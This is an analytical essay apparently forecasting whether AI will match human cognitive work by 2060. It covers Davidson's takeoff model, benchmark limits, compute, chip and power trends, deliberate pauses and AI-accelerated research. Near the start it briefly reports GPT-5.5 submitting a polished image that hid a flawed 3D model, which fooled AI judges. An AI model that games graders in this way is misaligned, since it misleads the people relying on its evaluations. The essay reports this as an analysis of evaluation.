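Developers also need a way to grade the work. The Center for AI Safety, which helps run the Remote Labor Index, tried replacing its human judges with AI, and the AI judges scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high, according to The Decoder. GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a building, but its 3D model of the building was flawed, and a judge could catch this only by opening and inspecting the model. Developers who trained a system using a judge that missed such tricks would reward the system for them.

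Developers can buy data they lack. Companies already sell it, and fourteen of them supplied the tasks for GDPx. Davidson expects rising investment and help from AI to increase the supply of data, as they do for computation, though he concedes that the amount of good data isn't already doubling every one to three years. It must also be possible to learn from little data, since a trainee lawyer becomes competent after a few years and perhaps a few hundred cases. A lack of data is therefore more likely to delay AI than to stop it permanently. But if matching the trainee's efficiency requires a new kind of algorithm, the data objection becomes the objection about paradigms.

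### Learning on the job

An accountant in her third year at a firm is more useful than one with the same training in her first week, because she has learned which client always sends the wrong form and what her manager means by "urgent". Developers usually stop adjusting a model's parameters before customers use it, so whatever an agent learns at work has to fit in its notes or in the limited text it can process at once. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has named the ability to keep learning on the job as one of the main things agents lack. He considers such problems difficult but solvable.

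Most benchmarks can't measure the ability, because each task starts afresh. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compared three tests of professional work and found that in all of them an AI system receives one set of instructions and hands in one set of results. It gets no feedback and doesn't need to know the company's policies or strategy.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on work closer to ordinary employment. The models did some of the research institute's own tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects, and had to gather context themselves. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the grading criteria on average, which is impressive for work that nobody had simplified for them, but well below what an employer would accept from an employee.

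Davidson's term "readily" allows a year for adaptation, which makes this objection easier to answer. A firm could retrain a model on its own records in that time, and the task would still count as one AI can do. AI would then need to learn a workplace within months rather than hours. The extra time doesn't help much when the job itself keeps changing. A diplomat in a new crisis, for example, has to learn within days, and Cotra thought this kind of ability might need long-horizon training.

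### Perception and movement

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that tasks people do without effort, such as walking through a cluttered room, can take far more computation than tasks they find hard, such as mathematics. Forecasters often set this observation, known as Moravec's paradox, aside by limiting their forecasts to desk work, but Davidson can't because he counts a plumber's perception and second-by-second decisions as cognitive.

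Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, estimates that reasoning with a language model takes roughly 10¹¹ to 10¹³ FLOP per second, and that handling objects or moving through a space takes roughly 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. At the price Davidson used, a dollar an hour for 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the second range costs $10 to $10,000 an hour. At $10,000, AI might be able to do a plumber's thinking but not profitably, so it would fail the test of doing it "readily". Computation would have to become a thousand times cheaper to bring that down to $10. If its price halves every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, that takes 25 years, or until about 2048 from when Davidson wrote. More efficient algorithms would bring the date forward.

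Bara's own example gives a far later date, with AI able to take over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after 92. Since Bara counts perception and control as physical, parity in Davidson's sense would require much of that later progress. But Bara lets the supply of computation grow by only 22% a year and assumes no improvement in algorithms. Physical work needs eight orders of magnitude more computation than the starting supply, which would take about 14 years to reach at the 3.6-fold annual growth that Davidson expected for training runs. Bara also considers the case where some physical tasks require infinite resources to automate. He assumes this without deriving it, and it can't be true of the plumber's thinking, which the plumber's brain does with finite resources.

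According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings, and they are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks. They can do little of the work in nursing or general repair, even under highly controlled conditions. Each year, robots have become able to do about 2% of the physical work they couldn't do before. If this rate continued, about an eighth of physical tasks would still be beyond them in 2060.

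That extrapolation is too pessimistic for parity, because it includes the limits of motors and fingers. Having a person operate the robot remotely would separate these physical limits from cognitive ones. If the person can repair the pipe and AI controlling the same robot can't, AI lacks a cognitive ability. If neither can, the robot needs a better body, which parity doesn't require. Anthropic's figures don't make this separation, so they don't show how much of a plumber's cognitive work AI still can't do. I expect a strict reading of "every" to be hardest to satisfy for this kind of work.

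### Whether AI needs a new paradigm

Some critics think that all these gaps have one cause, which scaling up won't remove. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has long argued that systems trained mainly to predict text don't acquire a proper model of the physical world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks need to work together with explicit, symbolic reasoning. If either is right, more training of the present kind would keep raising scores but leave some tasks out of reach. Davidson includes the possible need for new paradigms in his own best case for slow progress.

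The results from agents fit this view fairly well. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes the remaining failures less to the size of models than to their inability to keep an accurate picture of a long task. Letting the models think for longer mostly increased partial credit. Raising the share of tasks finished from about 14% to 20.5% required a stronger model and six times as much output. In late November 2026, the blogger thezvi complained in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's newest model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants. That is one reviewer's impression, but it resembles what Kirgis and colleagues saw in two other models.

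However, critics have trouble saying in advance which task will stay impossible. Agents now routinely do engineering work that earlier agents failed at, and the share of freelance projects that AI can complete has risen more than sixfold without an obvious change of paradigm. Researchers also disagree about what is missing. The collaborators of Kirgis and colleagues disputed whether the agents had failed because they lacked creativity, had poor judgement or could not let go of an early conclusion. Training might gradually reduce any of these weaknesses.

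Even if AI needs a new paradigm, the 2060 claim could be true. Researchers have more than thirty years to find one, with far more computation for experiments than they have today. A critic who expects AI to fall short of the claim has to believe both that a new paradigm is necessary and that it will take decades to find or develop.

### Why high scores reveal little about the last few per cent

Parity depends on the tasks that AI does worst, but a benchmark score is an average. Suppose the 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* were a random sample of office work. An agent that failed at 2.7% of such work would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 108 (0.973¹⁰⁸ ≈ 0.05). A perfect score would therefore be compatible with failure at one office task in forty. Ruling out failure at one in a thousand, at the same 5% level, would take about 3,000 tasks without a mistake.

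Real benchmarks aren't random samples either. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmark makers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train their models for the test. GDPval, OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations, covers only digital tasks and supplies the relevant information with each one. By February 2026, expert judges preferred the AI's work or called it a tie 74% of the time. Brand and Burnham argue that even a perfect score would mean that people delegate more and spend more time planning and checking, as programmers already do, not that AI could take over whole jobs.

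The remaining errors also change as models improve. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, which simulates projects lasting several weeks with thousands of emails, transcripts and other files. Weak models miss relevant files or produce unusable results. Strong models meet the obvious requirements but miss details that emerge only from combining several sources. Claude Fable 5 had the best overall score in June 2026 but met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. Graders can easily miss these mistakes too, so a benchmark may become less reliable as scores approach 100%.

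Low scores need the same caution. Experts deliberately made the tasks in one of Brand and Burnham's three benchmarks hard for models, and awkward software can hide what a model can do. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reports that agents completed about a quarter of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, which researchers at Berkeley built to test predictions that AI would surpass people in almost all jobs by 2027. This result is good evidence against those predictions but weak evidence about 2060, because within a few years agents had gone from failing OSWorld's two-minute tasks to completing most of them.

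### Setting probability aside for failure of the framework

A forecaster who doubts the premise doesn't have to discard the model. Let m be the model's probability of parity by 2060, q the probability that its framework is wrong, and r the probability of parity by 2060 if it is wrong. Then

P(parity by 2060) = (1 − q) × m + q × r

Davidson ran his model thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from ranges he considered plausible. In half of the runs, AI could automate all cognitive work by 2043, and in 80% it could do so by 2070. A straight line between these points gives roughly 70% by 2060, which serves as m.

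The choice of r matters as much as the choice of q. If AI needs a new idea to reach parity and nobody finds it in time, r is zero. If scarce data or a missing idea only delays everything by 20 years, r is the model's probability for 2040, or about 40%.

| If the framework is wrong | 10% set aside | 30% set aside |
|---|---|---|
| No parity by 2060 | 63% | 49% |
| Parity comes 20 years later than the model predicts | 67% | 61% |

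Reserving 10% of the probability for scenarios in which more computing is not enough therefore changes little, moving the median date for parity from 2043 to 2048. Reserving 30% moves the median to about 2063 and makes parity by 2060 slightly less likely than not, but only if AI misses that date in all of those scenarios. The evidence from agents supports a reserve for delay better than one for permanent failure, because human brains can do all of these tasks and AI's scores on long tasks are still rising.

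Two adjustments could raise the result again. Davidson's inputs already include a 4% chance that AI needs more computation than evolution used, so a forecaster whose estimate partly reflects the same worry would be counting it twice. The framework could also make the result too low, because Davidson gives about a 6% chance to a sudden jump around human level, equal to more than ten years of earlier progress, in which case r could be higher than m.

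## How fast spending, chips and algorithms can improve until 2060

If more computing would be enough for parity, the date depends on how quickly developers can increase the effective compute in their largest training run. That quantity is a product of three factors:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Fast progress in one factor can make up for slow progress in another, so the 2060 claim doesn't depend on which of them grows.

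Spending can rise in two ways, which Davidson treats separately:

dollars spent on the largest run = dollars spent on all computation × share used for the largest run

The largest training run can grow if the world builds more chips or if one developer uses a larger share of the existing ones. Increasing the share is quicker, but it soon reaches a limit. The *Takeoff speeds report* puts the realistic maximum at about 10% of the world's yearly computation, or 30% of all chips running for four months. After that, the largest run can grow only as fast as the world's total computation.

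### Davidson's assumptions before and after wake-up

In the Full Takeoff Model, spending follows its old trend until "wake-up", when governments, militaries and technology companies recognise how much money and power AI could bring them. Davidson assumes this happens once AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, according to the main text of the summary that Open Philanthropy published, though a footnote gives 3%. By his method of valuing tasks, 6% is worth about $3 trillion a year. He admits that this approach is crude, because he assumes that spending growth speeds up at wake-up instead of calculating how much investment would be profitable for a company.

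Converted from continuous growth rates into yearly multiples, his assumptions are roughly these:

| Factor | Before wake-up | After wake-up |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 2.1× a year until 2030, then in line with the world total | 2.6× a year at first, later 1.25× |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3× a year | 1.3× a year at first, rising slowly towards 2.4× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× a year | 1.4× a year |

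Davidson calls such numbers "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". To estimate how fast the world could expand chip production after wake-up, he looked at industries that had grown under heavy demand. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had increased its revenue by 14% a year over a decade and by 29% a year more recently. Munitions output in the Second World War mostly grew by 20% to 45% a year. A chip factory takes two to five years to build. He settled on 22% a year and said he would be surprised by less than 10% or more than 40%. He gives conflicting figures for the largest run's share of all computation, which triples each year after wake-up in one passage and doubles in another.

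Chips and algorithms respond to money more slowly, because in the model their progress depends on the total of all research spending so far. Each time that total doubles, FLOP per dollar doubles about 5.2 times and algorithmic efficiency about 1.25 times. Davidson expects yearly spending on chip research to grow by 17% after wake-up, up from 4% or 5%. If the total also grew at 17%, FLOP per dollar would double about every nine months. But the total includes decades of earlier research, so its growth rate takes more than ten years to approach 17%.

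The model also caps spending. About 60% of output goes to wages, and Davidson supposes that people might pay a similar share to rent chips if AI did the work of human brains. He reduces this to 10% to allow for AI's other running costs and the chance that it earns less than people do now. Since one training run can use at most a tenth of the world's computation, its budget can reach about 1% of world output, or $1 trillion. Bio Anchors capped it at about 0.25%. The cap on spending for chip research is 1% of world output in the summary and 3% in the full report.

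These limits rarely determine the result, because in most of Davidson's simulations AI reaches parity before the largest run gets that expensive. He expected the largest run to cost about $4 billion in 2030. If wake-up came that year and the run's share of computation could grow tenfold, its cost would take about 15 years to reach $1 trillion at the growth rates he assumed.

### What Epoch AI has measured since

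Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, shows the training computation of leading language models growing fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. This is physical computation, so it should be compared with the combined growth in Davidson's spending and FLOP per dollar. His figures imply 2.7-fold growth a year before "wake-up", the point at which the world recognises AI's potential, and 3.4-fold just after it. Developers have therefore scaled up faster than he expected them to even after wake-up.

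Total investment has also risen sharply. Davidson put investment in AI software and hardware at tens of billions of dollars. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned $725 billion of capital spending that year, 77% more than in 2025, though not all of it buys AI chips. This growth looks a lot like wake-up, but it has been building for years and started without anyone establishing that AI could do 6% of cognitive tasks.

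Rapid growth in training computation now leaves less room for growth later. According to Epoch AI, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, and its *Data Insights* estimates that total capacity grew 2.6-fold over a recent year. If training runs grow fivefold a year while capacity grows about 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of capacity doubles every year. Davidson expected that by 2030 developers could raise this share another 10- to 100-fold. With the share doubling every year, they would reach that limit in three to seven years, and training computation could then grow no faster than the supply of chips.

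For now, training runs still have some room to grow. The largest run Epoch AI knew of, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI found that in the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed AI chips equivalent to 2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% of full speed, a fairly typical rate for training, these chips could do about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in four months, or 16 times as much as xAI used for Grok 4.

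Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure. Crox's report card used a threefold gain each year, but *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for a far higher figure for catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the cost of matching a level that some model has already reached. A commenter thought 60-fold was too high and threefold too low, and that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score might plausibly fall 16- to 26-fold a year.

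To forecast parity with Davidson's model, however, we need to know how quickly algorithms reduce the cost of building a system more capable than any that exists. The catch-up rate doesn't measure this, because a developer can train a small, cheap model on a larger one's answers only after somebody has paid to train the larger one. The threefold figure is a more cautious choice. Together with fivefold growth in physical computation, it implies that effective compute grows about 15-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold growth Davidson expected and the 10.7-fold growth Crox calculated.

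### How much growth parity by 2060 requires

This example is an illustrative calculation, not a published forecast. If algorithms had become three times as efficient each year since 2020, they would be 243 times as efficient by 2025. A 2025 training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's, would then be worth about 10²⁹ effective FLOP relative to 2020 algorithms.

Davidson's median requirement of 10³⁶ is then seven orders of magnitude away. To reach it in the 35 years to 2060, effective compute has to multiply by an average of 10^(7/35), or about 1.6, each year. If the requirement is 10³⁹, the factor is about 1.9.

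Between 2008 and 2018, a slow decade for chips, FLOP per dollar grew by about 26% a year. That rate is low by recent standards for both chips and algorithms. If both improved at that rate from 2025 and spending on the largest training run never rose, effective compute would still grow 1.6-fold a year, just enough to reach 10³⁶ FLOP by 2060.

The disputed rate of algorithmic improvement changes the starting point but has little effect on the conclusion. If algorithms had improved only 1.3-fold a year since 2020, as Davidson assumed, the 2025 run would amount to about 2 × 10²⁷ effective FLOP. The growth needed by 2060 would then rise to about 1.8-fold a year to reach 10³⁶ effective FLOP and 2.2-fold a year to reach 10³⁹.

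Now suppose that the boom ends. From 2030 the budget for the largest run stays the same every year, while FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each double every 2.5 years. Over 30 years each doubles 12 times, which makes 24 doublings in all, or about seven orders of magnitude. Whether this is enough depends on how much happens before the freeze:

| Growth in effective compute, 2025 to 2030 | Effective FLOP in 2030 | Effective FLOP in 2060 |
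|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁹ | 2 × 10³⁶ |
| 3.6× a year, as Davidson expected | 7 × 10³¹ | 10³⁹ |
| 15× a year, as recently measured | 9 × 10³⁴ | 2 × 10⁴² |

Even if progress stopped for five years, the largest training run would pass 10³⁶ shortly before 2060, though it would fall far short of 10³⁹. With 3.6-fold growth until 2030, it would just about reach 10³⁹. So even if budgets permanently stopped rising, that wouldn't refute the 2060 claim unless the training requirement is very large or progress in chips and algorithms also slows.

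### Power, chip supply and money

Developers probably can't keep up the recent pace even until 2030. If the largest training run keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about 1.6 × 10³⁰ physical FLOP after five more years. Finishing such a run in four months on H100s, which draw about 700 watts each, would take about 370 million chips working at 40% of full speed. They would draw 260 gigawatts, more than half of average US electricity consumption. Chips five times as efficient would still draw 52 gigawatts. The 15-fold annual growth in the last row of the table is therefore unlikely to continue for all five years unless algorithms improve faster to compensate.

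The slowest path in the table has similar requirements, but 30 years later. With no growth until 2030 and a frozen budget afterwards, the 2060 run would use about 2 × 10³⁰ physical FLOP. If the energy needed for each operation halved every five years from 2025, that run would draw less than 3 gigawatts, about the output of two or three large nuclear reactors. Power shortages are a good reason to doubt that AI will reach parity in the early 2030s, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it will by 2060, provided that chips keep getting more efficient.

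Chip supply will also limit growth before long. If computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and FLOP per dollar grows 1.3-fold, real spending on AI chips is growing about 1.9-fold. Davidson thought overall chip production could hardly grow more than 1.5-fold a year, even if the world tried its hardest. He suspected that AI chip production was growing faster because manufacturers were switching capacity from other products. They can't keep doing that once AI chips take up most of the advanced factories, and supply then depends on how fast companies can build new ones. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, represents this kind of friction with adjustment costs, which make it expensive to expand computing capacity quickly.

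A teaching page from Stanford University explains that usable computation grows only as fast as its scarcest input allows, and that as chip supply improves, the shortage may shift to energy, memory or the connections between chips. The page's calculator takes its defaults from Epoch AI's research, but its default growth in chip production is 45% a year, far below Epoch AI's latest measurement of 2.5-fold a year. Even 45% yearly growth in physical computation would be more than enough to reach 10³⁶ by 2060 if algorithms doubled in efficiency every 2.5 years.

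Funding may limit the growth of computation before electricity does. Davidson caps spending on all computation at 10% of world output, or about $10 trillion a year, nearly 14 times what the four technology companies planned to invest in 2026. Their investment would reach that cap in under five years if it grew 77% a year, or in about 12 years at the slower rate Davidson expected after wake-up. Investors won't fund either rate of growth unless AI earns enough to justify it, and they could lose patience long before spending nears the cap.

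An investment crash would delay parity by only a few years if chips and algorithms kept improving. If it permanently cut the budget for the largest run by 90%, and chips and algorithms each kept doubling every 2.5 years, they would make up the loss in about four years. The eventual limit on the budget also matters little. Davidson assumed 1% of world output and Bio Anchors assumed 0.25%. At the same rate of progress, the lower limit would delay parity by about two and a half years.

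### Diminishing returns to research

The frozen-budget example holds training budgets constant but assumes that chips and algorithms keep improving at a steady rate, which is too optimistic. In Davidson's model, they improve steadily only if research spending keeps growing, because each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the one before.

Suppose companies and governments also freeze their research budgets in 2030. Accumulated spending on chip research had been growing by about 5% a year, so another 30 years at a constant budget would multiply it by 2.5. Each doubling of this research doubles FLOP per dollar 5.2 times, so FLOP per dollar would double about seven times instead of 12. Accumulated research on algorithms had been growing by about 20% a year, so 30 more years at a constant budget would multiply it by seven. But the returns to this research are lower, so algorithmic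 efficiency would double only three or four times.

Together these gains come to about three orders of magnitude instead of seven. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year until 2030, it would then reach only about 10³⁵ by 2060, a tenth of Davidson's median requirement. A long stagnation in research therefore threatens the 2060 claim more than the end of the investment boom does. But the stagnation would have to begin soon and last for decades, and this calculation leaves out any research by AI.

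Returns to chip research have already fallen. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, FLOP per dollar doubled about seven times for each doubling of accumulated research from 1970 to 2008, but only 4.3 times from 2008 to 2018. Davidson's model uses 5.2 doublings, based on the somewhat better returns since 2006 for graphics processors, the type of chip developers mostly use for AI.

He set a ceiling on FLOP per dollar and made the returns shrink towards zero as chips approach it, but he didn't investigate how close present chip technology is to its physical limits. He also pointed out that a new kind of hardware might allow faster progress, though nobody knows whether it will be ready when the present kind reaches its limits. Users of *GATE* can choose their own limit on hardware efficiency, which makes it easy to test a pessimistic view but doesn't settle which limit is right.

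If FLOP per dollar and budgets both stopped growing in 2030, algorithms that doubled in efficiency every 2.5 years would add only 3.6 orders of magnitude of effective compute by 2060. Assuming the largest training run grows 3.6-fold a year until 2030, it would reach about 3 × 10³⁵ effective FLOP by 2060, a third of the median requirement. Developers could close that gap by tripling the budget once, but they would have to increase it more than 3,000-fold to meet a requirement of 10³⁹ FLOP.

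The evidence on returns to algorithms research is poor. Davidson used the same image-recognition study as Cotra, which found that efficiency had grown by 52% a year. Research inputs in the field grew by about 20% a year over the same period, which implies roughly 2.5 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research. Like Cotra, he assumed slower progress for more general AI, so he halved the figure. In his simulations, he allowed values from 0.8 to 5.

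If algorithms improved threefold each year while research inputs still grew by 20%, the implied value would be 5.5, which is above his whole range. Algorithms may respond better to research than he thought, but it seems more likely that research inputs have grown much faster than 20%, especially counting the computation used for experiments. In that case, algorithmic progress will probably slow when growth in chip supply and budgets does.

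Nobody knows how far algorithms can improve, but the brain gives some reason to think there is a long way to go. By the age of 32, it has performed 10²⁴ FLOP, twelve orders of magnitude less than Davidson's median requirement. This comparison exaggerates the room for improvement, because some of the brain's learning happened in advance, through evolution. Still, in the frozen-budget example, algorithms only have to improve by less than four orders of magnitude after 2030.

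### Deliberate slowdown, regulation and war

People could also decide to stop AI development. Davidson allowed for ordinary testing before release, but Open Philanthropy's summary doesn't adjust for an unusually large effort to slow down out of concern about catastrophic risks, such as delaying deployment by more than six months. Forecasters have to judge this possibility separately, along with regulation and war, because past trends in chips and algorithms provide almost no evidence about it.

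The leading laboratories paused some of their training in 2026. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. It reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

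These pauses are evidence that companies will stop expensive projects when something alarms them, but they are far too short to make the 2060 claim false. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median date for parity of 2045 among simulations in which it comes before 2100, two years later than the median in Davidson's summary. To move a 2045 date past 2060, spending, chips and algorithms would all have to stop improving for more than 15 years, the equivalent of about 390 two-week pauses in a row. A permanent slowdown could have the same effect. If all three improved at half speed from 2027, the remaining 18 years of progress would take 36, and parity would arrive in 2063.

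A ban on large training runs alone might cause much less delay. If governments enforced one from 2030 to 2040 while work on chips and algorithms continued, developers could use ten years of improvements at once when it ended, and they might still reach parity around 2045. The ban would slow research somewhat, since researchers test ideas by training models. But to rule out parity by 2060, it would have to cover research too or last almost until 2060, and every country capable of such runs would have to comply.

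Rules about how people may use AI would delay parity only indirectly, by reducing the revenue that pays for larger training runs.

A war over Taiwan could destroy TSMC's factories or cut them off. Since a new factory takes two to five years to build and needs workers with rare skills, the world might lose a decade of growth in chip supply. That loss would not delay parity by 15 years unless algorithmic progress also stopped. Military rivalry can also speed up research. US spending on defence research, for example, grew by about 15% a year from 1950 to 1962.

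If the model's date is too late, the halt would have to be even longer to delay parity past 2060. With Crox's calculated date of 2030, it would have to last more than 30 years. A 10% chance of a long enough halt would lower the probability of parity by 2060 from 63% to about 57%. The 63% is based on Davidson's original dates and already allows for the possibility that the framework is wrong.

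## How partly capable AI could speed up further progress

The slow paths to 2060 described above assume that people do all the research on chips and algorithms. Davidson expects AI to take over a growing share of that research long before it reaches parity with humans, and its earnings to pay for bigger training runs. In a summary published by Open Philanthropy, he estimates that this help alone brings his date forward by about six years compared with Bio Anchors.

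Six years hardly matters to someone who already expects parity in the 2040s, but it matters more to someone who thinks the training requirement is very high. Suppose parity takes 10³⁹ FLOP. AI that adds trillions of dollars to the economy, or noticeably speeds up chip research, might need only 10³³. That AI would then help developers increase training compute by the last six orders of magnitude, which could otherwise delay parity past 2060.

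### How wide the gap is

When AI starts to speed up progress depends on the effective FLOP gap, the ratio between the training requirement and the effective compute needed for the 20% threshold. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, but he considers anything from about one to eight plausible and describes his evidence as weak.

Some of the evidence sets only an upper limit on the gap between the training compute needed for AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and the compute needed for parity. Davidson thought that even 300 times PaLM's training compute, or about 10²⁷ FLOP, wouldn't produce AI that could do 20% of these tasks. If parity takes 10³⁶ FLOP, the gap must then be less than nine orders of magnitude. The limit is probably lower now. By the earlier estimate, a 2025 training run the size of Grok 4's amounted to about 10²⁹ effective FLOP. The poor results of even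 newer systems on long professional tasks suggest that AI trained on that scale still couldn't readily do a fifth of cognitive work. If so, and if parity still takes 10³⁶, the gap is less than seven orders of magnitude.

Comparisons between language models suggest a gap of about five orders of magnitude. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as big as GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that getting from the threshold to parity might take two more improvements of that size, or a factor of 90,000. Extrapolated trends also implied that language models would need training runs about four orders of magnitude bigger to master some benchmarks than others, and real jobs vary more than benchmarks do.

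Comparisons of brain size suggest a much narrower gap. Among people, a 10% bigger brain goes with about five extra IQ points. In an extrapolation he calls heroic, Davidson estimates that a brain ten times as big would gain about 120 points, which he thinks would be enough to cross the gap. A network ten times as big might take 100 times as much computation to train, which would make the gap two orders of magnitude. But AI can be far better than people at some tasks and hopeless at others, so quite limited AI might reach the 20% threshold early. The gap would then be wider than brain size suggests.

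The difficulty of automating part of a job also suggests a narrow gap. Firms often have to redesign a job before a machine can take over some of it, so AI that can *readily* do a fifth of the work, meaning with less than a year of rearrangement, may have to be nearly as capable as AI that can do everything. Long training horizons for the last tasks would instead push the gap above five orders of magnitude. Davidson settles on four because a gap below two seems inconsistent with how gradually language models improve, and a gap much above five seems inconsistent with how steeply ability rises with brain size.

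### How much more work gets done

To estimate how much partly capable AI would help, Davidson adapts a model of automation from growth economics. Suppose that work consists of many equally important tasks and AI takes over a share x of them. People can concentrate on the rest, so their output on each remaining task rises to 1/(1 − x) times its old level. If AI keeps pace on its own tasks, total output rises by the same factor:

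minimum increase = 1 ÷ (1 − x)

AI will probably do more than keep pace, because developers can run far more copies than there were workers. How much that adds depends on whether extra work on one task can make up for a shortage of work on another. Economists often represent this with a CES function (the letters stand for constant elasticity of substitution):

total output = (average of output^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

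When ρ is negative, the scarcest tasks hold back the total, and they do so more strongly the further ρ is below zero. If AI's output on its own tasks grows without limit, output^ρ on those tasks shrinks to nothing. Only the human tasks still count towards the average, which gives

maximum increase = [(1 − x) × (1 ÷ (1 − x))^ρ]^(1/ρ) = 1 ÷ (1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, so the exponent is 1 + 2 = 3.

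| Share of tasks AI does | Minimum increase | Maximum increase |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25× | 1.95× |
| 50% | 2× | 8× |
| 75% | 4× | 64× |

For AI that can do 90% of tasks, the range is 10-fold to 1,000-fold, which helps explain why Davidson stopped worrying that the last 10% would cause a long delay. The upper figures depend heavily on ρ, for which he had little evidence. If ρ were −1, the exponent would be 2, and AI that did half of the tasks could at most quadruple output.

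The same formula applies to research, with research work per year in place of economic output. Davidson assumes that research on chips and algorithms is somewhat easier to automate than the economy as a whole. For example, AI that can do 20% of all cognitive tasks might do 40% of the tasks in this research, which would multiply the amount of research work done per year by between 1.7 and 4.6.

He also includes tasks that only machines and equipment can do, which limit what any number of AI workers could achieve. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AI at full parity, with no extra equipment, would speed up chip research about 100-fold but raise economic output only about sixfold. In research on algorithms, the equipment is the computing power used for experiments.

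### From more research to faster progress

Because improvements get harder to find, progress in Davidson's model stays steady only if research keeps growing. Economists call such growth *semi-endogenous*. In the simplest form of the model,

efficiency = constant × (all research so far)^r

Here r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research, about 5 for FLOP per dollar and 1.25 for algorithms.

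Suppose accumulated research on algorithms grows by 25% a year, as he expects after wake-up. Efficiency then grows by 31% a year (1.25 × 25%) and doubles every 2.2 years. If AI suddenly doubled the research done each year, the accumulated total would at first grow by 50% a year, and efficiency would double every 1.1 years. But if AI's contribution rose no further, efficiency growth would gradually fall back to 31% as the total caught up. Algorithms would end up 2.4 times (2^1.25) as efficient as they would otherwise be. Doubling chip research would eventually raise FLOP per dollar 32-fold, though most of that gain would take well over a decade to arrive.

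A single improvement in AI speeds up progress only temporarily, but progress keeps accelerating in Davidson's simulations because each larger training run lets AI take over more tasks, including research tasks. He also allows for crowding, since 100 researchers achieve less in one year than ten do in ten years. Crowding matters a great deal when the extra researchers are thousands of copies of AI working at once, and he ranks it third among the inputs that affect the length of takeoff, behind the training requirement and the gap.

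With his best-guess inputs, developers without AI's help would take about 12 years to get from the 20% threshold to full automation. With its help they take about five. Davidson noticed that a much simpler calculation gives almost the same ratio. Let u be the share of tasks that AI can't yet do, and suppose that u falls steadily as training runs grow. Without help, developers move at a speed of 1 and need 0.8 units of time to get through the last 80% of tasks. With help they move at a speed of 1/u, which is the minimum increase from the formula above, and the time they need is

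∫ u du from 0 to 0.8 = 0.8² ÷ 2 = 0.32

That is 2.5 times as fast.

Developers could also get more out of partly capable AI by letting it think for longer. OpenAI found that when a model wrote 100 solutions to a maths problem and then chose the best, its results improved as much as if it had been 30 times bigger. When AI is close to matching humans, developers would have enough hardware to run an enormous number of copies, and Davidson thinks the extra thinking this allows could make up for a training run that was 10 to 1,000 times too small. Including this possibility brings the date in his best-guess scenario forward by about another five years.

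### Why a wider gap brings parity sooner

With the training requirement fixed, a wider gap means that AI starts helping earlier. Let D be the distance to the requirement and G the gap, both in orders of magnitude, and let v be the yearly progress people would make alone. With a 2.5-fold speed-up across the gap,

years to parity = (D − G) ÷ v + G ÷ (2.5 × v)

D is 7 if effective FLOP must rise from 10²⁹ in 2025 to 10³⁶. This example uses 0.4 for v, which is roughly Davidson's figure for the period after the largest training run has reached its maximum share of the world's chips. If the gap is one order of magnitude, developers spend 15 years reaching the threshold and one year crossing the gap. If the gap is four orders of magnitude, they spend seven and a half years reaching the threshold and four years crossing the gap. Takeoff lasts four times as long with the wider gap, but parity arrives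 four and a half years sooner. The actual difference in arrival dates is probably smaller, because diminishing returns reduce the speed-up more when the crossing is long.

Some arguments for slow progress therefore also suggest that partly capable AI could speed it up, which weakens them somewhat. If the hardest tasks need very long training horizons, the training requirement for full capability is high, but AI can probably do many easier tasks with far less training, so the gap between the two requirements is wide. Davidson's simulations account for this by correlating high requirements with wide gaps. This makes it rarer for a high requirement to come with a narrow gap, the combination most likely to delay parity past 2060. A better argument for a late date is that AI will be of little practical use until it can do whole jobs, so people would have to make most of the progress without its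 help.

### What AI already contributes to AI research

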